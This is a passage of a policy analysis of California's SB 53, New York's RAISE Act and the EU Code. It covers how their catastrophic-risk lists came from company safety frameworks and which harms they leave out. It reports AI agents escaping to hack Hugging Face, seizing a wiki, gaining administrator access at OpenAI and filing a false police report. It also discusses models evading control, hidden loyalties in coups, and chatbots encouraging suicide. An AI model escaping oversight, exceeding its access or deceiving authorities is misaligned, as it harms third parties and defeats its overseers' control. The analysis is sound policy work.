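The public nuisance claim will be harder to prove than the claim that OpenAI misled people. Hugging Face can point to a specific intrusion, but a public nuisance has to affect a community or a substantial number of people. Bonta argues that future escapes could endanger almost anything connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. He also cites attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. A court would have to decide how much weight to give harm that has not happened yet, which is also the central difficulty in defining catastrophic risk.

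OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Bonta describes OpenAI as less cooperative, saying it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

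Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other organizations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several other incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property.

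### Proposals to amend SB 53

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. In a LinkedIn post on August 21, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53. The company had lobbied against the bill in 2025.

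OpenAI's wording would fit the Hugging Face attack well. It sets no minimum for casualties or damage, and the word "could" means developers would have to watch for dangerous conduct before anyone lost data. But it is narrow in other ways. The agents that took over a German wiki apparently stole nothing confidential, and a false tip to the police need not bypass any security controls. An attack on OpenAI's own systems would not involve a third party. In July, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, and an escape of that kind could be more dangerous than the theft of a few datasets.

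A simpler change would be to drop the requirement of death or injury from the items on loss of control and stolen weights. Legislators could limit reports to cases where a model reaches outside systems or gains high-level access inside the company, so that developers would not have to report every trivial test failure. The state would learn about more incidents than under OpenAI's proposal, but this change would not by itself make companies monitor their models, and they can only report the escapes they notice. The two changes would therefore work better together.

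Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, argued that expensive monitoring could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. The danger to small companies depends on how legislators write the duty. They could limit it to large frontier developers, as they did with most of SB 53. Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

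Wiener did not respond when Politico asked about OpenAI's request. In July, he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that his work was not finished because AI keeps changing. By September he was more openly critical of the veto of SB 1047, telling Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." On September 3, he joined other lawmakers, including Alex Bores, in calling on the leading companies to slow AI development.

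OpenAI had made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that there might not be enough time to pass the change. In September, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the criticism. A spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs" but did not mention any amendment. The act's annual review does not cover the list of reportable incidents, so changing the list would require a new bill.

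## How far company policies shaped the laws

Researchers and companies often describe the frontier AI laws as derived from company safety policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call those policies a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This description is largely true of the duty to publish a framework, less true of the list of harms, and not true of the severity thresholds.

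### The lists side by side

The company policies here are the first versions.

| Text | CBRN | Cyber | Autonomy or control | Manipulation | Automated AI research | Residual clause | Severity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Autonomy and replication | No | Only in notes on level 4 | No | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples |
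| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Model autonomy | Yes, as persuasion | Part of model autonomy | No, but a promise to look for unknown risks | "Many individuals" or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Biological only | Yes | Autonomy, as misuse | No | Yes | No | No figure |
| SB 1047, final text | Creation or use of a weapon | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Crimes with limited human oversight | No | No | Yes | Mass casualties or $500 million; for weapons, mass casualties only |
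| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Creation or use of a weapon | Only as an unattended crime | Crimes with no meaningful human intervention | No | No | No | 100 people or $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help | Only without meaningful human oversight | Four unattended crimes; evading control | No | No | No | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | No | No | No | Same as SB 53 |
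| EU Code | Attacks or accidents | Yes, including attacks that people direct | Loss of control | Yes | Part of loss of control | No, but companies must search for other risks | No figure |

The autonomy column changes the most. Anthropic and OpenAI each had one category for models that act or copy themselves without people. American legislators split it into two items, crimes a model commits unattended and evasion of control. SB 1047 had only the first in its definition, and SB 53 has both. Either can happen without the other. If a thief launches an agent and leaves it alone to steal a fortune, the agent hasn't evaded its user's control. A model that ignores a stop command has evaded control even if everything it does is legal.

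Only one of the three items in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names weapons. The other two cover a model acting without meaningful human oversight and a model evading the control of its developer or user. Google DeepMind's first policy, by contrast, treated all four of its domains as ways for people to misuse a model.

### What the laws took from the policies

The best evidence that company policies shaped the laws is in SB 53 itself. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Legislators knew they were making a voluntary practice compulsory.

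This finding supports a link between the company policies and the duty to publish, but it does not cover the list of dangers. Hacking, biological attacks and loss of control appear in a different finding. The legislature cited the governor's working group and testimony at its own hearings as evidence of catastrophic risk.

The frameworks that SB 53 requires also resemble the company policies in structure. METR identified nine common elements in those policies, and five have close equivalents among the ten topics that a framework must cover: capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, accountability and updates. SB 53 omits the most demanding elements. Most of the policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight of the twelve also set conditions for halting development. Under SB 53, a developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to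 release a model, but it does not have to set conditions for halting either release or development.

When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The endorsement doesn't show that Anthropic wrote any of the text. In February 2026, Anthropic made the fairly modest claim that the principles behind voluntary standards had "helped to inform" early AI policy, and gave as examples laws that require developers to publish frameworks. Anthropic has a reason to claim this credit, because it had hoped from the start that its policy would influence legislation, but the claim is consistent with the texts.

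Industry had a more visible effect on the definition of catastrophic risk through lobbying than through company policies. Legislators removed human-directed cyberattacks from the definition after trade groups objected to the wording. The first OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies both covered such attacks, so in this case industry pressure moved the law away from the companies' own policies.

Company test results also had some influence. The California governor's working group cited OpenAI's warning about biological threats, which supports a link between what companies found in testing and the state's decision to cover weapons. The warning would have been useful evidence even if OpenAI had never published a framework.

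### Where the list of dangers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is at least as close to SB 53's list as any company policy is. Its three examples of dangerous abilities closely match SB 53's items, including evading human control, whereas Anthropic had written about autonomy and replication. The order's reporting rules also used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which California later adopted.

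The government texts are still not independent of the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the earlier White House commitments. The dates are more consistent with the company policies and government texts sharing a common source than with either being based on the other.

Some of the same people also worked on several of the texts. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and METR with the idea of a responsible scaling policy, so the term "responsible scaling" in Wiener's earlier bill, SB 294, may not have come from Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then helped write the EU Code. The Frontier Model Forum describes identifying extreme AI risks as a joint effort by developers, independent researchers and specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Legislators would have heard much the same list of risks whether they consulted people inside or outside the companies.

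Automated AI research is a useful test of whether states copied their lists of risks from company policies. In METR's table of December 2025, six of the twelve policies cover it, while five have a separate category for autonomy, misalignment or loss of control. A legislature copying the industry's list would have had about as much reason to include one as the other, but California, New York and Illinois all included evading control and omitted automated research. The omission may instead be due to how the laws define catastrophic risk. Faster research injures nobody by itself, so it fits awkwardly into a definition that requires a single incident with casualties or property damage. Legislators may have read the policies closely and still found no way to use that category.

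The severity thresholds are the clearest evidence against the view that the laws derive from company policies. The dollar figures in the first Anthropic and OpenAI policies were more than a hundred times SB 53's. The Forum says that company frameworks drew on practices in nuclear energy, finance and national security. It cites the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" and gives no number. Nothing in that tradition leads to SB 53's threshold of 50 people, which California's legislators chose themselves.

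The EU relied less on company policies to decide which risks to cover. The Code's drafters had to apply the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, and the examples in the Act's recital 110 come more from the G7 than from any company. This helps explain why the Code covers manipulation and requires a search for further risks. The drafters did borrow from the format of company policies, since the Code's measurable risk tiers work much like capability thresholds. The Code soon influenced guidance for developers in turn. In August 2025, weeks after the Code's publication, METR (2025) released a sample framework that draws "primarily" on the Code and only secondarily on existing company policies.

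### How the policies changed

By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025, the leading companies had already moved away from their original lists of risks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to a list of research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. It removed persuasion from the framework, choosing to handle it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

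SB 53 covers radiological and nuclear weapons and evasion of control, which OpenAI no longer tracked as full categories. It omits self-improvement, which OpenAI had just made a full category. If legislators drew on company policies, they used earlier versions.

Google DeepMind's list grew instead. Version 3.0 of its framework, published on September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, added "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google as defining this risk in terms of models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The EU Code, which Google had signed, had made a risk of the same name compulsory in July. The timing and the shared name suggest that the Code prompted the change, though Google may also have had its own evidence that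 models were becoming more persuasive. By this version the company had also extended its biological category to all CBRN weapons and added misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the same five areas and adds a new kind of threshold, the tracked capability level.

Anthropic has changed its list the most. It had written its most detailed tests for autonomous replication, but in October 2024 it demoted this capability to a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and preparation. It had concluded that the abilities it originally described did not justify stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for automated AI research.

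In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy. It dropped its general promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the field to less careful competitors. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. The previous version had treated cyber operations as an ability under assessment, not as a formal category.

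The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned models in positions where sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself

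Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition. For new chemical or biological weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that injured sixty people would be far less severe than that but could meet SB 53's threshold.

### Separate documents for the law

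Companies have dealt with this divergence by writing a second document. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyber offense, all four CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. When Anthropic removed nuclear and cyber risks from its voluntary policy two months later, the compliance framework already covered them.

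OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code and takes its categories almost entirely from them. Its CBRN item covers "attacks or accidents", as the Code does. Its loss-of-control item recombines two parts of autonomy that had been separated: models that evade a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

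The law required OpenAI to cover those categories, but OpenAI set the thresholds within them and took much of the content from its existing policy. For example, the middle tier for CBRN repeats the "high" biological and chemical threshold from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

OpenAI's published document does not fully match SB 53 or the Code. It illustrates severe harm with "greater than 50 fatalities", while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and lists no tiers for it, arguing that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, even if OpenAI may be right about monitoring. For the purposes of the Code, the published document is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more information.

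OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the company still uses the framework for important decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's use of two documents could weaken SB 53, because the act penalizes broken promises only if they are in a developer's "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now named the Governance Framework as that document. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, OpenAI could argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework was voluntary. The state could reasonably disagree, because the act defines a framework by its content, not its title. The act's ban on misleading statements would also still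 apply to what OpenAI says about catastrophic risk in either document.

Anthropic's rewrite raises a similar problem. In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments. When it dropped its own promise to pause, it did so openly and explained why at length. But if only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, the law did not require that explanation.

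### Who can change the legal lists

California's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers who must comply, but not the list of harms. The Department of Technology has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether outsiders can check this, and what thresholds federal law and international standards use. These questions make sense for computing power and revenue but would help little in deciding whether the law should cover manipulation.

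The omission of "catastrophic risk" has limited effect because the department can only make recommendations, and changing any of the definitions still takes a bill. Legislators will receive an annual reminder about some of the definitions. The department can also comment on the harms, though it hasn't been asked to.

Incident reporting is slightly more flexible. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then follow those instead. If Congress required companies to report every theft of model weights, California could accept those reports without amending SB 53, but SB 53 would not require developers to follow the stricter rules.

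New York has more flexibility because the new office in its Department of Financial Services could probably use its rulemaking power to clarify terms that California left undefined, such as "serious injury" or "single incident". Those clarifications might determine whether a borderline disaster counts. Adding manipulation or automated research to the law would probably still require a bill, which the office can recommend in its annual report.

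In the EU, changing the definition of systemic risk means amending the AI Act. The Commission can adjust the Act's computing threshold much more quickly, through a delegated act, so here too it is easier to change which models the law covers than which harms. The Code's list of four risks is easier to revise than the definition, because Article 56 of the Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice. A review could also shorten the list, as the drafters did when they removed discrimination. Signatories must also look for systemic risks that aren't on the list, so a company can assess a new danger before the Code is revised.

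Whether this amounts to lock-in depends partly on what companies do beyond the legal minimum. Most of the companies examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offense. If neither the law nor the company has a process for finding new risks, the list of covered risks may stay the same mostly out of habit.

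Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation could carry the gap into federal law. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, with priority for four areas: biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It acknowledged that these areas might need to change over time. But its proposed annual review, like California's, covers the criteria that determine which developers must comply, not the risk areas.

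However, legislators have rewritten these definitions quickly. California substantially changed SB 53's definition in two months, and New York replaced its own before the original took effect. Companies have also kept changing their voluntary policies, and no state law prevents a developer from testing for risks beyond those the statute lists. "Lock-in" is therefore too strong a word for company practice, but it describes the state definitions fairly well now that three states share one. A legislature that wanted to add automated AI research would have to persuade the other two states to follow or give up the common wording that made the definition attractive to copy.

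## Harms the definitions leave out

Shortly before California passed SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave legislators a list of dangers from frontier models that was much longer than the one in the bill. Three of the larger dangers have no item of their own in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk:

- Mass persuasion. The committee cited research that chatbots can be more persuasive than people, and a secret experiment on Reddit in which bots posed as real users to change people's minds. It warned that such methods, used at scale, could undermine democratic institutions.
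- Systemic failure. If hospitals and banks all depend on a few models, a flaw in one of them could disrupt a whole sector.
- Concentrated power. People who control powerful systems might use them to suppress dissent and spread propaganda.

The definition could apply to one of these dangers only if it led to a listed kind of conduct, for example if a ruler used a model's expert help to make nerve gas and released it on protesters. The committee justified the three listed kinds of conduct by saying that each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. Mass persuasion arguably meets the same standard, since a campaign used to need thousands of skilled canvassers to argue with every voter individually. The committee did not explain why the bill left out mass persuasion.

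The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Researchers who study past AI incidents need categories for those risks too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose about risk, using an MIT taxonomy that includes discrimination, manipulation of specific targets, concentrated power and harm from several AI agents interacting.

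### Political manipulation

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Earlier that month, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) also describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-generated images,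 audio or video, including material they had made themselves.

Domestic campaigns use the same technology openly. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). Campaigns also use AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Bayar warns that a campaign's chatbot may make promises the campaign does not endorse (*Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, 2026).

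It is unclear how many votes any of this changed, but experiments suggest that a conversation with an AI can have a substantial effect. A change of opinion does not always lead to action, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied both. It found sizable effects on political behavior. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are now more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

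SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out political manipulation mainly because they cover only certain kinds of conduct. Persuading voters doesn't involve a weapon or a cyberattack, and it isn't one of the four listed crimes. A stolen election also could happen without killing anyone or damaging property, and a campaign of millions of conversations would be hard to call a single incident. The closest listed crime is theft by false pretense. A model that raised money for a fictitious candidate without supervision would be committing that crime, but it would have to collect more than $1 billion to meet the definitions.

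The EU Code requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The Iranian operation is a fairly clear example, since the operatives had a strategy and ChatGPT helped them carry it out. The chatbots that repeated the Talarico video are a harder case because nobody designed them to spread it. The Code separately lists a tendency to produce misinformation as a possible source of systemic risk, so a developer might still have to consider it.

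Other laws cover parts of the problem. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result, but the state would struggle to prosecute people in Russia. California is phasing in a requirement that developers embed hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, as Cease, Weaver and colleagues explain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025). Neither law applies to a chatbot that persuades people through written conversation.

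### Self-harm, sexual deepfakes and discrimination

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. A Florida mother had already sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, over the death of her 14-year-old son.

Suppose one chatbot contributed to sixty such deaths in a year. The total would exceed SB 53's casualty threshold, but the deaths would come from sixty separate conversations rather than a single incident. The conduct would not qualify either. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a felony in California, but it is not one of the four crimes SB 53 lists, and a chatbot that does so has not evaded anyone's control.

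California dealt with this harm in a separate law, SB 243, which Newsom signed in the same session. It requires operators of companion chatbots to make disclosures, issue reports and have protocols for preventing self-harm, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. It is debatable whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion chatbot. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned certain companion chatbots for minors. The families can also sue under ordinary product liability and negligence law, as the Raines did.

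The EU Code asks developers to consider public mental health when they identify systemic risks. A developer could argue that the danger is not specific to the most advanced models, because users can form the same attachments to much weaker companion chatbots. The developer would still have to report a death in which its model was involved.

Sexual deepfakes are further from the American definition, because a user normally directs the model and the images damage a person's dignity and privacy. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok chatbot made large numbers of sexualized images of real women and children, and California's Attorney General opened an investigation. None of the three listed kinds of conduct covers making such images. If an unsupervised agent made them and demanded money to keep them private, that would be extortion, which SB 53 lists. But the harm would have to reach the severity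 threshold, and severe distress may not count as a serious injury.

The law on sexual deepfakes is nevertheless the most complete discussed here. California's AB 621 strengthened civil liability for platforms that aid and abet deepfake pornography, as Cease and colleagues note. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In the EU, an amendment to the AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps since December 2, 2026. The Code lists non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among its examples.

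Discrimination meets no part of the American test. It is not a listed kind of conduct, it usually happens through many small decisions, and a lost job offer is neither an injury nor damage to property in the usual sense. Much older laws address discrimination, however. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 under civil rights statutes that do not mention AI, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him. A federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools.

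Most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer protection, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, but not all of the proposals have become law. In 2025 Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to give notice when AI made employment decisions and barred them from using it for those decisions without human review.

In Europe, the main doubt is whether bias is specific enough to advanced models to count as a systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* suggests that, because risk combines probability and severity, "specific" could refer to the level of risk that advanced models create rather than the type of harm. Bias could then qualify even though older models were biased too, as long as newer ones made large-scale discrimination much more likely or more damaging.

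### Power, war and surveillance

Seizing a government by force has traditionally required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could replace many of those people, removing an important check on coups. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful models. The leader could be a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company.

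SB 53 treats the first two dangers differently. If a general orders an army's AI systems to support a coup and they obey, they have not evaded their user's control, so the definition applies only if a system commits a listed crime unsupervised or helps with a weapon. If a company secretly builds a model to obey its own chief executive and sells it to the army, the model evades its user's control as soon as it obeys the executive instead of the army. The definition could then apply, provided that more than 50 people might die.

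The federal exclusion covers only lawful activity, so it would not protect a coup. But people can also entrench power legally. For example, a governor might replace independent-minded civil servants with AI agents that carry out every instruction. The exclusion would not apply, because a governor is not part of the federal government, but the definition does not cover the governor's actions anyway.

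The EU Code goes further. It includes concentration of power in its examples of risks for developers to look for, and it defines "use" of a model to include use by the developer itself. A company would therefore have to consider what its own leaders might do with its models, and employees would be in the uncomfortable position of assessing their employer as a threat. Criminal, constitutional and competition law may also apply, but the first two may not help much after a successful coup.

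Companies have had to set their own limits on military use and surveillance. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. In February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

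The federal exclusion removes these uses by US agencies from SB 53 and the RAISE Act as long as they are lawful, but it does not cover foreign governments. If a foreign army let a model choose and strike targets without human review, and it unlawfully killed sixty civilians in one attack, California or New York could argue that the conduct would be murder if a human had done it. That argument would fail if an officer had meaningfully reviewed each target. Surveillance falls outside the definition no matter who does it, because it is not a listed kind of conduct.

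The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) also restricts "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups. Only a person can be a frontier developer, so a government that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under the RAISE Act.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A general-purpose model with civilian customers is still subject to the Code, but its developer could reasonably leave out military uses when identifying risks. The law of armed conflict limits what armies may do, and the US Constitution limits surveillance by American officials. Neither requires a developer to assess how its model might contribute to harm from war or surveillance, and people abroad have few practical ways to enforce either.

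### Dependence and automated research

Dependence on a few models can cause harm suddenly or slowly. One faulty update might cause medication errors in fifty hospitals on the same morning. This could be a single incident with enough casualties to meet the definition's threshold, but the definition would exclude it for the same reason it excludes the dosing error at the water plant.

The slow version of this harm also involves no single incident, and there may never be a victim who can prove an injury. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. Only 1 percent considered AI their most credible source. People may come to depend on AI for information without particularly trusting it.

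Two papers describe where slow changes like this could lead. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces both, institutions may respond less to what people want, even if no model attacks anyone. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

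Both papers argue that such harms could happen, but neither shows that they are likely. They do show that a law limited to single incidents depends on an assumption about how AI disasters happen. The European Commission's Code does not make this assumption. Its open search for risks includes critical sectors, and it treats compounding or cascading effects as a reason to take a risk more seriously. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires banks and insurers to manage their dependence on outside technology suppliers, but no equivalent law protects voters.

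Automated AI research is a source of risk more than a harm in itself. The American definitions do not name it, and the usual method for setting thresholds does not suit it well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares companies' thresholds and proposes common limits. For misuse, it starts from expected harm and estimates how much AI adds to the harm that would occur anyway, but it uses a separate approach for automated research.

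SB 53 could apply indirectly to automated AI research if the research made it foreseeable that a model would evade control and kill people. The EU Code more directly lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and it covers part of the danger under loss of control. No other law appears to require developers to assess this danger.

### Three groups

The eight cases fall into three groups, depending on whether another law targets the harm and whether the EU Code applies to the developer.

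| Group | Harm | What keeps it out of SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by other law | Chatbots and self-harm | Kind of conduct; single incident | Open search, under public mental health | SB 243; product liability and negligence |
| Covered by other law | Sexual deepfakes | Kind of conduct; severity threshold | Open search | AB 621; Take It Down Act; EU ban on nudification apps |
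| Covered by other law | Discrimination | Kind of conduct; single incident; severity threshold | Open search, but the developer may decide it is not systemic | Civil rights law; EU equality law |
| Reached mainly by the EU Code | Political manipulation | Kind of conduct; severity threshold; usually single incident | Compulsory | Some laws on deepfakes and labels |
| Reached mainly by the EU Code | Seizing or entrenching power | Kind of conduct; sometimes the federal exclusion | Open search, under concentration of power | General criminal, constitutional and competition law |
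| Reached mainly by the EU Code | Dependence on a few models | Kind of conduct; for slow harms, also single incident and severity threshold | Open search | Resilience rules for EU finance |
| Reached mainly by the EU Code | Automated AI research | Causes no listed harm by itself | Compulsory, as part of loss of control | None found |
| No hook on the developer found | Military targeting and surveillance | Federal exclusion; for foreign governments, usually the kind of conduct | Military and national security systems exempt | Law of armed conflict and constitutional limits, which bind governments |

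The boundaries between these groups are not strict. For example, the law covers deepfakes of candidates more fully than persuasive chatbots. If a developer decides that concentration of power is not a systemic risk of its model, and the AI Office does not object, that harm in practice belongs in the third group.

### Arguments for a short list

Companies often leave a danger out because they do not know how to test for it. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object that a company should leave out a danger only if it can show that the chance of catastrophe is low, and that not understanding the danger is a reason for more caution.

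Persuasion has also become easier to test. In one part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to watch an unrelated video, watch a human advocate argue for an immigration policy, or discuss the policy with a chatbot from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. Afterwards, they measured what participants thought of the policy. A developer could run a similar test before releasing a model. The test would not show who will use the model or how many voters will listen, but weapons tests have a similar limitation, since they do not show who will try to build a weapon.

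Discrimination is even easier to test for, since a developer can submit the same job application under different names. Difficulty of testing therefore does little to explain why the definitions omit the first group of harms. It is a better reason for leaving out entrenched power and slow dependence, for which nobody has a convincing test. But it cannot explain why the definitions omit automated research, which companies already test for.

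A short list of harms also makes duties clearer. Governor Hochul objected that the first RAISE Act was vague, and the EU's experience gives her objection some support. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* finds it uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination, environmental damage or models' false statements in practice, because the Code deals with them only indirectly.

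But clarity matters most when a company can be liable for failing to prevent a harm, and SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer could comply by saying it does essentially nothing about these risks because it does not consider them important. Requiring a similar statement about manipulation would add little uncertainty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument for disclosure and, if anything, for disclosure about more subjects. A clear rule is possible even for the third group. Without defining a catastrophe, a state could require developers to publish whether they allow customers to use their models for mass surveillance.

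Free speech is a stronger objection, at least for political manipulation. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. Developers could make the same argument against a duty to report on manipulation, because someone would have to decide which persuasion is harmful. A narrow rule about bots that pretend to be human would be easier to defend than one about distorted beliefs.

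The free-speech objection is much weaker for the other omitted harms. A rule on self-harm restricts what a chatbot may say, but in May 2025 the judge in the Florida case declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Rules on military use, dependence or automated research would mostly govern what companies and models do rather than what they say.

Supporters of a narrow definition can also say that other harms belong in other laws. This argument works fairly well for the first group, where specialized statutes can protect victims in ways that SB 53 could not. The families of teenagers who died need someone to sue, which a published framework would not give them. The narrow laws do not take away these remedies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that duties under the RAISE Act add to those in other laws and do not limit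 existing rights.

Even in the first group, most of the other duties fall on employers, platforms or chatbot operators. The developer of the underlying frontier model may know the most about the model's flaws but have no duty to look for them. The argument fails for all of the third group and, in the United States, for most of the second.

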